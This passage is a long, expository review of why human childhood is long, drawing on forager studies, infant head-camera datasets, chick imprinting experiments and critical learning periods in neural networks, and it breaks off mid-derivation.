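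Kaplan and colleagues report that at 20 an Ache hunter brings in only a quarter as much per hour as a man in his mid-thirties, and a Hiwi hunter about half as much. Hagen reads Koster's results as showing that hunting skill generally grows faster than this and then changes less. However, only 7 per cent of Koster's records came from people under 20, and 0.2 per cent from children under 10, so they provide little evidence of how hunting skill begins. People may peak later at other kinds of work. The Tsimane of Bolivia, who both farm and hunt, produce food most efficiently in their forties, according to *The Tsimane Health and Life History Project*.

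The age of peak skill is a poor guide to when a person can manage alone, because people can feed themselves before they hunt as well as the best hunters. Ache men aged 21 to 24 bring in 3,450 calories of meat a day, which is more than they eat, though only half what older men bring in.

### Learning or growing

Kaplan and colleagues argue that childhood is long because human foraging takes a long time to learn. Chimpanzees get about 95 per cent of their diet by picking it, and most of it is ripe fruit. Human foragers get about 8 per cent of their calories that way. They extract another 32 per cent from the ground, hard shells or tree trunks, and hunt the remaining 60 per cent.

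Their theory includes a model of how long natural selection should let childhood last. Suppose that a person who spends *t* years developing will produce *P*(*t*) a year as an adult, and that the risk of dying is μ a year. More preparation raises *P*, but it also raises the chance of dying before it pays off. Other things being equal, expected lifetime output is proportional to

*e*^(−μ*t*) · *P*(*t*)

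where the first term is the chance of surviving the years of preparation. Output is greatest when

(1/*P*) · d*P*/d*t* = μ

so childhood should continue until another year of it would raise adult output by no more than the yearly risk of death. At the safest age this risk is about 1 per cent for foragers and 3.5 per cent for chimpanzees. An extra year that adds 2 per cent to adult output is therefore worth it for a human but not for a chimpanzee.

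The model shows that long childhoods and long lives can evolve together, but not that learning is the reason, because children also spend those years growing. The simplest rival explanation is that children are too small and weak to get much food, however much they know.

Under both explanations, children should become proficient at collecting easy foods first. Pretelli and colleagues tested this with published records of 714 children and adolescents in 28 societies. On average, a five-year-old gathered about 20 per cent as much as a 20-year-old, and a ten-year-old about 50 per cent. Children reached adult levels for fruit and shellfish by adolescence, but were still improving at getting tubers and game as they entered adulthood.

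The researchers treated the amount gathered as proportional to skill raised to a power, η, which they estimated separately for each kind of food. If η is 2, a child with half an adult's skill gets only a quarter as much food. If η is 0.5, the same child gets about 70 per cent as much. They estimated an 89 per cent probability that η is higher for tubers than for fruit, and an 86 per cent probability that it is higher for game than for fruit. But "skill" here covers everything about a forager that improves with age, including height and strength. The study therefore supports the idea that foods that are harder to get take longer to master, but not that learning is the reason.

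Adults with little practice provide a better test. Anthropologists who live with foragers soon pick fruit as fast as their hosts, but Kaplan and colleagues know of none who can dig roots or crack nuts as fast, or hunt as well. They also report, based on unpublished data, that most young Ache men who grew up on reservations hunt much less well with traditional weapons than older men who grew up in the forest. These adults have the strength, so they must lack knowledge or practice.

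Studies of children tend to count against the idea that foraging takes up childhood because it is hard to learn. Pretelli and colleagues cite an experiment in which Hadza children who had been away at boarding school were as good at gathering food as those who had stayed at home. Among the Mardu of Australia, children who walked faster caught more lizards. *Foraging and the importance of knowledge in Pemba, Tanzania* found that children on the island who knew more about local plants and animals did not bring back more food. If the idea were right, people should also learn the hardest tasks last. But when Lew-Levy, Ringen and colleagues (2021) interviewed people in Tanzania and the Republic of Congo for *The Life History of Learning Subsistence Skills among Hadza and BaYaka Foragers*, they found no relationship between a task's difficulty and the age at which people had learned it.

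This evidence suggests that body size limits much of what children can gather, while knowledge and practice limit full-grown hunters. Learning then explains the rise in output between 20 and 35 better than it explains why a ten-year-old produces so little. Kaplan's theory could still be right if hunting well at 35 requires starting at ten, but nobody has followed the same foragers long enough to find out.

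Local conditions also affect how early children find their own food. Hadza children forage from an early age, while !Kung children in the Kalahari forage very little. The nut groves that some !Kung rely on can be about 10 kilometres from water, and a child could easily get lost on the way. A !Kung ten-year-old who depends on adults for food may therefore be no less able than a Hadza child of the same age who doesn't.

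### The cost of a growing brain

Small bodies may be the problem, but that doesn't explain why children grow so slowly. Between the ages of 5 and 10, forager children gain about 10 per cent of their body weight a year, compared with 16 per cent for chimpanzees of the same age.

In 2014, Christopher Kuzawa and colleagues suggested that a child's brain uses energy that the body would otherwise use to grow. They combined scans of the brain's glucose uptake with measurements of brain size from birth to adulthood. The brain's demand peaked at about the age of five, when it was equivalent to 66 per cent of the energy the body uses at rest and 43 per cent of all the energy it uses in a day. For an Ache child eating 1,500 calories a day, the brain's share would be about 650. From infancy to puberty, children put on weight most slowly when their brains needed the most glucose.

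*The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* cites older estimates that differ from Kuzawa's, with the brain using 87 per cent of resting energy in newborns and 44 per cent at the age of five. If these are right, the brain's share is already falling by the time growth is slowest. Kuzawa's figures are probably better because they come from measured glucose uptake, but the brain's energy use and the body's growth could change together with age without one causing the other.

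Some independent evidence suggests that a child's energy budget is limited. Hagen describes a comparison of children in industrial countries with children of the Shuar, who live by gardening in Ecuador. Both groups used about the same total energy for their size, but the Shuar children used more of it for activity and fighting infection, and grew less. A brain that needs more energy could plausibly slow growth in the same way.

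Gurven and Walker suggest that children also grow slowly because smaller children need less food. An Ache woman between 35 and 45 has about four dependent children. If Ache boys grew as early and as fast as chimpanzees, each would need 25 per cent more food by the age of 18. If all her children grew that way, a mother of 42 would need to find an extra 1,267 calories a day. This explanation and Kuzawa's could both be right, since slow growth can save energy for both the brain and the parents.

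Neither account explains all of childhood. The brain reaches adult volume at around six, according to *Trajectories of Brain Lactate and Re-visited Oxygen-Glucose Index Calculations*, and by the mid-teens most children are growing fast. But Ache boys of 16 still produce much less food than they eat.

### Childhood as a time to explore

The psychologist Alison Gopnik argues that children's inefficiency is useful. Any learner has to choose between exploiting the best option it knows and exploring others that may be better. Exploring often wastes effort, so a person who has to find their own food can't do much of it. Gopnik suggests that a protected childhood solves this problem by letting people explore first, while others feed them, and exploit what they have learned later.

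She compares this to a search method in computing that starts very random and gradually "cools". In a common version, the probability of choosing an option with estimated value *Q* is proportional to *e*^(*Q*/*T*), where *T* is the temperature. If two options have values of 2 and 1, a learner at a temperature of 5 picks the better one only 55 per cent of the time, so it keeps learning about both. It picks the better one 73 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1, and more than 99 per cent of the time at 0.2.

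Some experiments fit this idea. In 2014 Gopnik and colleagues showed children and adults a machine that lit up when certain blocks were on it. Four- and five-year-olds were better than adults at working out an unusual rule, that the machine needed two blocks of the right kind together. In a later experiment by Emily Liquin and Gopnik, some blocks won the player stars and others lost them. Adults soon avoided blocks that resembled a losing one. Children kept trying such blocks and lost more stars, but more often discovered the true rule.

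Becoming less random is only part of what changes with age. In 2023 Anna Giron, Charley Wu and colleagues had 281 people aged 5 to 55 search a grid for valuable squares in a game. Children chose more randomly, but they were also worse at using one square to predict its neighbours, which is a limitation rather than a strategy.

These games last minutes, and the players lose nothing important in them. They are reasonable evidence that children explore more than adults, but they cannot show that childhood became long for this reason, or how many years of exploration a person needs. Gopnik's account is also compatible with the others, because a child who is too small to hunt has time to explore.

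### Who provides the care, and how much they teach

All these explanations assume that somebody else provides the food, and among foragers the mother rarely does this alone. Kaplan and colleagues found that men produced more calories than women in all but one or two of ten societies. Hadza women past childbearing spend 22 to 52 per cent more time getting food than younger mothers, depending on the season. Anthropologists still disagree about whether fathers or grandmothers mattered more in human evolution.

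Other people also hold and comfort the babies. In 1987 Edward Tronick and colleagues reported that Efe infants in what is now the Democratic Republic of Congo spent about 60 per cent of their time with people other than their mothers by 18 weeks of age. An average of 14 people had looked after each infant. Nikhil Chaudhary and colleagues watched 18 young BaYaka children in the Republic of Congo and reported in 2023 that they got about nine hours of close contact and attentive care during the day, often from ten or more people. Not all foragers share care this widely. !Kung mothers, for example, carry their own infants for most of the day.

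New parents need support as well. !Kung women have their first child at about 19, and their families typically still help to feed them in their mid-twenties, when they have two or more children, according to *Emerging Adulthood, a Pre-adult Life-History Stage*. In Hagen's simulations, a couple with children always ran short of food at some stage unless the two adults together produced more than three adults need. Only two of the ten forager societies he compared reach that level, so by this measure most couples cannot raise children without help, even in their prime.

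Forager children learn a great deal without lessons. *How Do Hunter-Gatherer Children Learn Subsistence Skills?* (Lew-Levy, Reckin and colleagues, 2017) reviews descriptions of how they learn. Parents take infants foraging and give them small versions of tools. From early childhood, children spend much of the day in mixed-age groups, where they learn by playing, watching and joining in. Most can collect food well by late childhood. Adults teach difficult skills such as hunting and complex toolmaking more directly, but mainly to adolescents.

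No one has a reliable figure for how much of this learning comes from teaching. In the interviews, the BaYaka more often said someone had taught them, and the Hadza more often said they had learned by watching. Harder tasks involved slightly more teaching in both groups. But people may not remember how they learned something as small children, and researchers disagree about whether giving a toddler a digging stick counts as teaching. It seems clear that these children have company nearly all the time but get formal instruction only occasionally.

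### Self-control, brain networks and the law

A person who can find food may still lack the judgement to live safely without an adult. Psychologists call part of this judgement executive function, which includes abilities such as keeping a plan in mind and resisting an impulse. In one simple test, a light suddenly appears and people have to look away from it, against their natural reaction.

The largest study of how executive function develops, by Brenden Tervo-Clemmens, Beatriz Luna and colleagues in 2023, combined results from more than 10,000 people aged 8 to 35 on 17 tasks. Performance improved quickly between 10 and 15 and more slowly until 18, then levelled off between 18 and 20. Self-control in emotional situations may take longer to develop. In 2019 Grace Icenogle, Laurence Steinberg and colleagues studied more than 5,000 people aged 10 to 30 in 11 countries. Their ability to reason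 calmly reached adult levels at about 16, but traits such as restraint when tempted were still developing after 18.

Brain scans give an even later age. In 2025 Alexa Mousley and colleagues analysed scans of the brain's wiring in about 3,800 people, from newborns to 90-year-olds. Between the ages of about 9 and 32, the wiring changed in a fairly consistent direction, mostly towards more efficient connections between regions. After that, the direction of change shifted. Journalists took this to mean that adolescence lasts until 32.

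None of these results establishes the age at which a person can manage alone. Test scores level off when people stop improving, which may be long after they are good enough to get by. Fifteen-year-olds already do nearly as well as adults on many of the executive function tasks. The turning point at 32 is an average across different people and depends on which features of the wiring the researchers chose to measure. Many !Kung women have raised several children by that age. The turning point falls within the range of ages at which hunters are most productive, but no study has linked the two.

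The law sets a single age of adulthood because officials cannot test everyone's judgement. Most countries use 18, which is also the upper limit of childhood in the United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child, though Scotland uses 16 for many purposes and Mississippi uses 21. The legal age can change even when young people's abilities have not, as it did when England lowered its age of majority from 21 to 18 in 1970.

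## Recording what a child sees and hears

For a long time, researchers could sample what a child sees and hears only in short visits. In the 1980s, for example, Betty Hart and Todd Risley recorded 42 American families for an hour at a time over two and a half years. From about 2008, psychologists including Hanako Yoshida and Linda Smith put small cameras on infants' heads and found that an infant's view of a room is very different from an adult's.

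### How much of a child's life the cameras catch

Smith's group at Indiana University collected head-camera video from 100 infants aged three weeks to two years. *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets* (Ramirez, Clerkin and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. Parents fitted a headband that held the camera just above the infant's nose, and the researchers asked them to record six to eight hours of ordinary life with nobody from the laboratory present.

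In *SAYCam*, Sullivan, Mei and colleagues followed fewer children for longer. Three infants wore a camera for about two hours a week from 6 to 32 months of age. *BabyVLM-V2* (2025) gives the total as 478 hours. According to *Do Blind Spots Matter for Word-Referent Mapping?* (2025), the researchers urged families to record one hour at a fixed time each week and the other at a random time. One child's recordings total 194 hours, including the 61 hours used for the small model that O'Doherty described.

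*The BabyView dataset* (Long, Sparks and colleagues, 2024) describes 868 hours of recordings from 31 families, made with a sharper camera mounted on a child's safety helmet. *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences* (Frank, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the collection had grown to 2,701 hours from 51 children by October 2026. The project is aiming for 4,000 hours, according to its *Dataset* page. That is roughly the time one child is awake in a year, and the recordings so far amount to about two-thirds of it.

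*The First 1,000 Days (1kD) Project* (Raviv, Hasenfratz and colleagues, 2026) put cameras in the rooms instead, recording 15 American homes with 17 infants for 12 to 14 hours a day over a median of 944 days. The total of 1.18 million hours counts each camera and microphone separately. In the eight homes analysed most closely, the recordings cover an average of about 10,200 hours of family life per home, and the infant is in the room for only some of those hours.

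| | Children | Ages | Hours per child | Share of waking time at those ages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indiana recordings | 100 | 3 weeks to 24 months | 6 to 8 | About 0.1% |
| SAYCam | 3 | 6 to 32 months | About 160 | About 2% |
| BabyView | 51 | 5 months to 3 years | About 53 | About 0.5% |
| First 1,000 Days | 17 | Birth to about 31 months | 3,200 to 7,200 | About 30 to 70% |

The shares assume 4,000 waking hours a year, or 11 a day, which is too many for a newborn. The hours in the last row come from seven homes, because the eighth was recorded much less. Those hours are probably too high, because when people checked a sample of the minutes in which software had detected the infant, the infant was absent from about a quarter of them. Even so, the First 1,000 Days recordings cover far more of each child's life than any of the head-camera collections.

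### Faces, then hands

In the Indiana recordings, infants under three months old have faces in view for more than 15 minutes of every hour. The faces are usually within two feet of the camera, with both eyes showing. By the first birthday, faces are in view for about 6 minutes an hour, and hands have become more common. Smith and Slone report that in more than 85 per cent of the images with hands, the hands are touching or handling an object. Throughout the first year, three people account for about 80 per cent of the faces an infant sees.

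The infant's own body causes much of this change. A baby sees whatever adults bring to it until it can sit up, grasp things and bring them to its own eyes. After 12 months, cluttered scenes increasingly alternate with long spells in which a single object fills much of the view. Indiana University describes the earliest scenes as slow to change and dominated by faces, ceilings and other large, stable things. Sitting, reaching and crawling later bring faster changes and more objects.

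Smith and Slone suspect that children born with cataracts later have trouble seeing a face as a whole because they missed seeing faces up close in their first months. They suggest that surgery cannot provide these views later, because an older baby behaves differently and people hold it differently. The experiments on monkeys reared without seeing faces give this idea mixed support.

### A few objects, seen again and again

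Infants see a small number of objects very often and most others rarely. Yang, Sepuri and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying infants' everyday experiences with objects*, ran object-detection software on 3.2 million frames from BabyView to find objects whose names children learn early. Chairs and toys appeared very often, while penguins hardly ever did. Children tended to learn the names of common objects earlier, but this link disappeared once the researchers controlled for how often people say each word and how concrete its meaning is. About 29 per cent of the software's detections were wrong, so the counts for rare objects are doubtful.

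Even within one kind of object, a few individual things account for most of a child's encounters. The psychologist Carolyn Mervis kept a diary of her one-year-old son's encounters with what the family called ducks. Most involved a toy mallard, a soap dish and a Donald Duck sweet dispenser. Mervis worried that nobody could learn what a duck is from those. Yet when infants of 6 to 12 months hear a familiar name, they look towards a picture of the right kind of thing, even if they have never seen that particular one.

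Ramirez and colleagues looked for Mervis's pattern in 87 mealtimes recorded by the parents of 14 infants aged 7 to 11 months. They took an image from the recordings every five seconds, and assistants noted which individual objects it contained from eight kinds, including cups, spoons and chairs. On average, the most common object of a kind accounted for 48 per cent of an infant's encounters with that kind, and the top three for 78 per cent. The most common table accounted for 75 per cent and the most common chair for only 29 per cent, presumably because a home has more chairs than tables.

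These encounters are repetitive but not identical. The same cup may be upright, upside down in a sink or half hidden by a hand. To measure the variety, the researchers took the images of one infant's encounters with one kind of object, such as cups, compared the mix of colours in every pair, and linked the most similar tenth of the pairs. The images formed dense clusters with fewer links between them, a pattern the researchers call "lumpy". About 20 per cent of images had no link to any other, compared with 43 to 50 per cent when the researchers shuffled the labels identifying each image's infant and object.

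They argue that this mixture helps a learner to generalise. Many views of one cup teach the learner how its appearance changes with angle, light and surroundings, and the appearance of other cups changes in similar ways. The rarer cups connect what the learner knows about its own cup to the rest of the category. This goes against the usual advice in machine learning, which is to train on as many different examples as possible.

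To test the argument, Ramirez and colleagues built pairs of small training sets from computer-drawn objects and from photographs of animals' faces, with six categories in each set and the same number of images in both sets of a pair. For example, one set drew evenly on all the dogs, while the other, "lumpy" set had many varied views of a few dogs and fewer of the rest. The researchers trained three neural networks from scratch on each set, then tested how well they classified new individuals. The networks learned both kinds of set almost perfectly, but those trained on the lumpy sets did better with new individuals, by about four percentage points on average. This held for every network and both sources of images.

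The result makes the infants' narrow experience less puzzling, but the effect was small, and the training sets had only 250 photographs of each kind of animal. Greater variety might still produce better learning with more data. A few individuals dominated the uneven sets, and they also appeared in more varied views than individuals in the even sets. The researchers have not separated the effects of these two differences. The networks also had a correct label for every image, which infants do not, and nobody has yet tried the same comparison on infants.

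### How often speech matches sight

A child could learn the word "ball" easily if people said it only when a ball was in view. *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often speech matched what was in view, using 325 hours of speech from 19 BabyView children. The researchers used CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained on pictures and captions from the web. CLIP turns a picture and a sentence into two lists of numbers, which are more similar when the sentence fits the picture better. For each utterance, the researchers used the best-matching frame recorded while the person was speaking.

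Only 12.6 per cent of what adults said passed the threshold for a good match. The figure was about 16 per cent in some families and 8 per cent in others. Much of the rest was conversation between adults, or talk about things elsewhere, such as the cows a child would see in Ohio. To check the scores, 80 people tried to match an utterance to one of four frames, or a frame to one of four utterances. They were right more often when CLIP's score was higher. But CLIP does make mistakes, and it gave a fairly high score to an offer of a fork in a kitchen where no fork was visible.

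Frank and colleagues tried another method on the larger BabyView collection, using a commercial AI model to classify whether each utterance referred to something visible. The model classified 10 per cent of utterances as doing so. Comparing a sample of its answers with human judgements raised the estimate to about 16 per cent. The two studies agree well, considering how different their methods are.

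BabyView contains an average of 697 utterances an hour, including the child's own. If only 10 to 16 per cent of these refer to something in view, a child still gets roughly 70 to 110 such moments an hour, or about 280,000 to 450,000 in a year of 4,000 waking hours. The true number is probably lower, because families may be more likely to switch the camera on when they are playing and talking.

In *EgoBabyVLM*, Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) compared infant video with the material that companies use to train AI models. They measured how well each picture matched its own words, then paired each picture with random words and measured again. If the words were unrelated to the pictures, shuffling them would make no difference.

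Their alignment score measures how far apart the two sets of results are. Let *P* be the distribution of match scores for the true pairs, *Q* the distribution for the shuffled pairs and *M* the average of the two. The score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

*A* = ½ Σ *P* log₂(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log₂(*Q*/*M*)

with each sum running over all possible match scores. *A* is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap at all. Lin and colleagues computed it with CLIP and with a newer network that can also take in video:

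| | CLIP | Newer network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Infant video (BabyView) | 0.012 | 0.059 |
| Adult head-camera video | 0.017 | 0.043 |
| Instructional video | 0.193 | 0.418 |
| Captioned photographs | 0.916 | 0.969 |

As a check, they put the wrong captions on a quarter, half, three-quarters and then all of the photographs. The score fell at every step.

It would be a mistake to read 0.059 as meaning that 6 per cent of speech matches what the child sees. Suppose that 12 per cent of the true pairs match so well that no shuffled pair ever scores as high, and that the other 88 per cent are no better than random. Then

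*A* = ½ [0.88 log₂(0.88/0.94) + 0.12 log₂(0.12/0.06)] + ½ log₂(1/0.94) ≈ 0.06

which is about what the newer network gives for infant video. The low score is therefore compatible with the finding that one utterance in eight refers to something in view. By the same calculation, instructional video would need about 62 per cent of its pairs to match. The ranking of the materials is more trustworthy than the exact scores, since the two networks differ fivefold on infant video and disagree about whether it is better aligned than adult video.

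Both networks also learned from web pictures, so they may miss matches in a baby's blurred and tilted view. They can't use a pointing finger, a parent's gaze or what somebody said a minute ago. The score may therefore underestimate what a child gets from the same moment.

### How many words a child hears

*Baby Scale* (Feng, Tan and Frank, 2026) puts the number of words children receive in early development at between 10 million and 100 million. Its transcripts from individual BabyView families ranged from about 1,000 to 725,000 words, mostly because some families recorded far more than others.

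The First 1,000 Days recordings allow a more direct count. In Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues (2026), *The Richness of Experience*, the transcripts for eight infants contain roughly 6 to 27 million words each. The families differ less than this range suggests, because recording lasted 990 days for some and only 495 for one, and the children spent different amounts of time in the recorded rooms. During long stretches of talk, the rate varied only from 2,670 to 3,806 words an hour. To model the children's learning, the researchers assumed that a child hears such talk for two hours a day in the early months and eight hours a day from 14 months. At the median rate of about 3,520 words an hour, eight hours comes to 28,000 words a day, or about 10 million a year.

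These totals include all the speech near the child that software could transcribe, regardless of who was speaking or to whom. Compared with a person's transcripts, the software's had about 51 errors per 100 words, but the speech was faint and overlapping, and two people's transcripts of it differed at a rate of 49 per 100. The word count for each clip was much more reliable than the words themselves.

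Hart and Risley estimated from hour-long samples that by the age of four the children of professional parents would hear about 45 million words, and children in families on welfare about 13 million. But the lower figure came from only six families, and later studies with day-long recorders found a much smaller gap. In 2023 Elika Bergelson and colleagues reported on day-long recordings of 1,001 children on six continents. Children who heard more adult talk produced more speech, but the mother's education made no clear difference.

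Societies differ most in how often people talk directly to small children. Marisa Casillas and colleagues found in 2020 that Tseltal Mayan children in a Mexican village heard less than four minutes of speech an hour addressed to them, compared with about 11 minutes in similar North American recordings. For young Tsimane children in Bolivia, Alejandrina Cristia and colleagues estimated less than a minute per hour of daylight. Yet the Tseltal children began to babble and use words at about the usual ages. They heard much more speech between other people than speech addressed to them, and the First 1,000 Days totals would have counted that overheard speech. Nobody has yet made comparable counts of all the words children hear in a wide range of societies.

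Families also differ in which words they use. Raviv and colleagues compared eight of their homes with CHILDES, an archive of transcribed conversations with children from many studies. They counted a word as shared between two collections if its rates in the two were within a factor of two. About half the words in a typical collection were shared with at most three of the other eight. A researcher who pools a few hours from each of many homes therefore gets a vocabulary that no single child hears.

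### What the recordings miss

A head camera records what is in front of the child's face, not what the child is looking at. When infants shift attention, their head and eyes usually line up within half a second, and Ramirez and colleagues cite evidence that 80 per cent of their gaze falls within 20 degrees of the centre of the image. But a circle 40 degrees across can include most of a high chair's tray, with a cup, a bowl and a spoon on it.

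SAYCam's vertical field of view was too narrow to show much of what the children held. BabyView's camera covers 100 degrees vertically and 75 horizontally, so it can capture an adult's face and the toy in a child's hand together. Cameras also record detail that a young baby cannot see. The First 1,000 Days cameras film the child from the walls, so they record who was there and what people said but not the child's own view.

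The few families who agree to this are unusual. All three SAYCam children were firstborns with academic parents. In 24 of the first 31 BabyView families, at least one parent had a graduate degree, and seven of the families were those of researchers in the field. The First 1,000 Days families varied more in income and ethnicity, but they all lived in the United States. Most BabyView recording takes place indoors, for privacy. *A year of nouns from English learning infants' daily lives* (2025) describes another project, *SEEDLingS*, which recorded a full day of sound and an hour of video each month from 44 babies aged 6 to 17 months. But these babies were also learning English.

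Families also choose what to leave out. BabyView parents have six months to withdraw a recording. In the First 1,000 Days project, the cameras switched off after dinner and parents could pause them at any time. All 15 families asked for deletions, but only 297 hours in total. The children can also have their recordings erased when they turn 18. Quarrels, illness and night feeds are probably overrepresented in the missing hours.

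The largest gap is at the start of life. SAYCam begins at six months and BabyView at about five, so both miss the early months when a lack of patterned vision can do lasting harm. Of these four collections, only the Indiana recordings show the first months from the baby's position, and they contain less than a day's waking time from each baby.

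## Whether the timing and order of early sight matter to animals and to networks

Researchers can't learn from recordings what would have happened if a baby had seen something else, and they can't ethically control everything a baby sees. They have therefore turned to newly hatched chicks, which can live without a parent, and to neural networks.

### Chicks that have seen one object

In Justin Wood's laboratory at Indiana University, chicks hatch in darkness and then live alone in chambers where the only objects are those shown on screens on two of the walls. A newly hatched chick imprints, which means it becomes attached to the first conspicuous moving thing it sees, normally its mother. In the chamber it imprints on a virtual object and tries to stay near it, so researchers can infer what it recognises from which screen it stands beside. A computer can run hundreds of these trials on each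 bird.

In the original experiment, reported in *Newborn chickens generate invariant object representations*, Wood (2013) showed each chick a single object for its first week. The object rocked back and forth through 60 degrees, so the chick never saw it from most angles. In the second week, one screen showed this object from any of 12 viewpoint ranges, 11 of them new. The other showed an unfamiliar object of the same size and colour, always from the angles the chick was used to. Pixel by pixel, the unfamiliar object was usually the closer match to what the chick had seen, so a chick that only matched images would usually have gone to the wrong screen. Pak, Lee and colleagues (2023) report in *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* that 87 per cent of the chicks nevertheless recognised their own object across the new views.

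Chicks can learn faces this way too. *Face recognition in newly hatched chicks at the onset of vision* reports that chicks raised with one virtual human face could tell it from most others. But in *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features*, chicks raised with a line drawing of an object could not recognise the object even after more than 100 hours with the drawing.

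The object also has to move naturally. Wood (2016), in *A smoothness constraint on the development of object recognition*, found that chicks raised with smoothly moving objects learned to recognise colours, shapes and their combinations, while those raised with jerky ones were severely impaired. *A chicken model for studying the emergence of invariant object recognition* also found that smooth motion worked better than abrupt motion, although its chicks could generalise from as few as three images. The evidence on speed is weaker, because Lemaire (2020), in *No evidence of spontaneous preference for slowly moving objects*, found that chicks strongly preferred fast objects, while an earlier study using similar objects had reported a preference for slowly rotating ones. Both studies tested preference rather than recognition, so their disagreement doesn't undermine the findings on smooth motion.

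Some of a chick's expectations seem not to depend on what it has seen. Wood, Ullman and colleagues (2024), in *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, raised four chicks with an object that went behind one of two screens and always came out from behind the other. After thousands of these impossible events, the chicks still searched where the object had disappeared, as did four chicks raised with normal events. The chicks may simply have gone to the last place they saw the object, but that wouldn't explain another experiment, in which a virtual screen slid in front of the object and carried it off to one side. Seven of eight chicks went to the correct side. These chicks had never before seen one object hide another.

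### Networks in the same chamber

Wood's group has also built copies of the chambers in a video-game engine. A virtual chick moves around the copy, turning its head, and a program records its view. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, trained networks on 80,000 of these images for each version of the chamber. The images had no labels. Instead, training relied on the fact that two views a moment apart probably show the same thing. If *z*ₜ is the network's description of frame *t*, and *s* measures how similar two descriptions are, the loss is

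*L* = −log { [*e*^(*s*(*z*ₜ, *z*ₜ₊₁)/τ) + *e*^(*s*(*z*ₜ, *z*ₜ₊₂)/τ)] / Σ *e*^(*s*(*z*ₜ, *z*ₖ)/τ) }

where the sum covers all the other frames in the batch and τ is a constant, here 0.5. The loss falls when a frame's description becomes more like those of the next two frames, and less like the rest.

The researchers tried this with two kinds of network. A convolutional network applies the same small grid of weights at every position in an image, so it treats a pattern the same way wherever it appears. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and has to learn how they relate. Because it has fewer assumptions about space built in, engineers generally expect it to need more data. But transformers of every size recognised the object from new angles at least as well as the chicks, though the smallest scored lower than the rest. Convolutional networks scored about seven percentage points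 higher still.

Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, measured how much of this the networks had learned. The table gives the percentage of images from new viewpoints that a simple classifier assigned to the right object, using the network's descriptions of the images. Guessing would get 50% right.

| Convolutional network | Before training | After training |
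| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 layers | 52.5% | 77.2% |
| 10 layers | 60.1% | 88.9% |
| 34 layers | 76.1% | 80.3% |

The 34-layer network scored 76 per cent before it had learned anything, so its design and the classifier accounted for most of its accuracy. The classifier had an advantage over the chicks because it learned from labelled images covering 11 of the 12 ranges of viewpoint, but it still did better than chance when those images covered only one range. The researchers also tested, without labels, whether each network made larger errors when redrawing the unfamiliar object. Most did, but the published statistics imply a difference of only about a fifth to a quarter of a standard deviation.

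For a rough comparison of data, Pandey and colleagues count one image for every tenth of a second awake. At that rate a chick would see 80,000 images in just over two waking hours, and about 3 million in its first week. The networks had far fewer distinct images than the chick sees in a week, but the transformers went through their 80,000 images 100 times, which makes 8 million presentations, more than twice the chick's total. The million photographs often used to train a network are for learning a thousand categories, so it is misleading to contrast them with the one object a newborn needs.

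Networks that control a virtual body, and so choose what they see, have done much worse. Pak and colleagues trained 312 of them with a reward for finding new views. All the chicks imprinted, but 37 per cent of the networks did, and 5 per cent recognised the object from new angles. Garimella, Pak and colleagues (2024), in *A Newborn Embodied Turing Test for Comparing Object Segmentation*, rewarded agents for keeping the object large in view, and their basic agents learned to approach it. But none could reliably recognise it against a new background, though the chicks could. These agents probably had enough data but lacked a good way of learning from it, because networks that only watched had learned to recognise an object in a similar chamber.

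The order of the frames can also matter. In Pandey, Wood and Wood (2025), *Computational origins of shape perception*, transformers at first grouped objects by colour, but after training on views of one object, most grouped new objects by shape. They failed to learn this if the researchers shuffled the frames, and mostly failed if the virtual chick kept its head still or jumped from place to place. The effect of shuffling is unsurprising, because the transformers' learning rule treats neighbouring frames as views of the same thing and can't work when the order is random. Real chicks' trouble with jerky motion is more informative, because no researcher chose their learning rule.

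### A network with a cataract

Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, tested whether a poor start can lastingly impair a network. They trained one to sort photographs, each 32 pixels square, into ten categories. To imitate a cataract, they shrank each photograph to 8 pixels square and enlarged it again, which destroyed the fine detail. After a certain number of epochs (passes through the training set), they switched to clear photographs for 160 more epochs.

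If the blur lasted longer than about 40 to 60 epochs, the network never fully recovered. At worst, it made three times as many errors as a network that had seen only clear photographs. The researchers then blurred the images for 40 epochs at different points in training. The harm was greatest around epoch 30, when accuracy was still rising fast. Later blurring did little or no harm.

Networks that began with upside-down photographs or swapped category labels recovered quickly. Random noise in place of the photographs did less harm than blur, perhaps because a network learns nothing from noise but learns from blurred photographs to manage without detail. Similarly, growing up in the dark can prolong the critical period in animals.

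To explain the lasting harm, Achille and colleagues measured how much the network's output depends on each weight. For a weight *w*, this quantity, the Fisher information, is

*F*(*w*) = average of [∂ log *p*(*y*|*x*)/∂*w*]²

where *p*(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the network gives to category *y* for image *x*. If *F* is near zero, a small change in the weight hardly affects the output. The total over all weights rose steeply early in training, then fell once accuracy levelled off. Sensitivity to blur followed much the same curve.

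A network that had seen only clear photographs relied most on its middle layers. Blurred photographs made it rely more on the top layers, which deal with the image as a whole. If clear photographs came early enough, the network relied heavily on its middle layers again, but later it could not make this change. These results describe well what goes wrong, but they don't establish that the rise and fall of Fisher information causes the critical period. Anything that peaks while the network is learning fastest would match the sensitivity curve equally well.

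Later work found critical periods in much simpler networks. *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) gave a network two input pathways, rather like two eyes, and blurred one of them early in training. The network's ability to combine the two suffered permanently. The same happened in deep linear networks, which only multiply and add, but not in shallow ones. A network with two layers of weights in each pathway suggests why. Its output is

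*y* = *a*₁*b*₁*x*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂*x*₂

and if *e* is the remaining error, training changes the first pathway by

Δ*a*₁ = η*b*₁*x*₁*e* and Δ*b*₁ = η*a*₁*x*₁*e*

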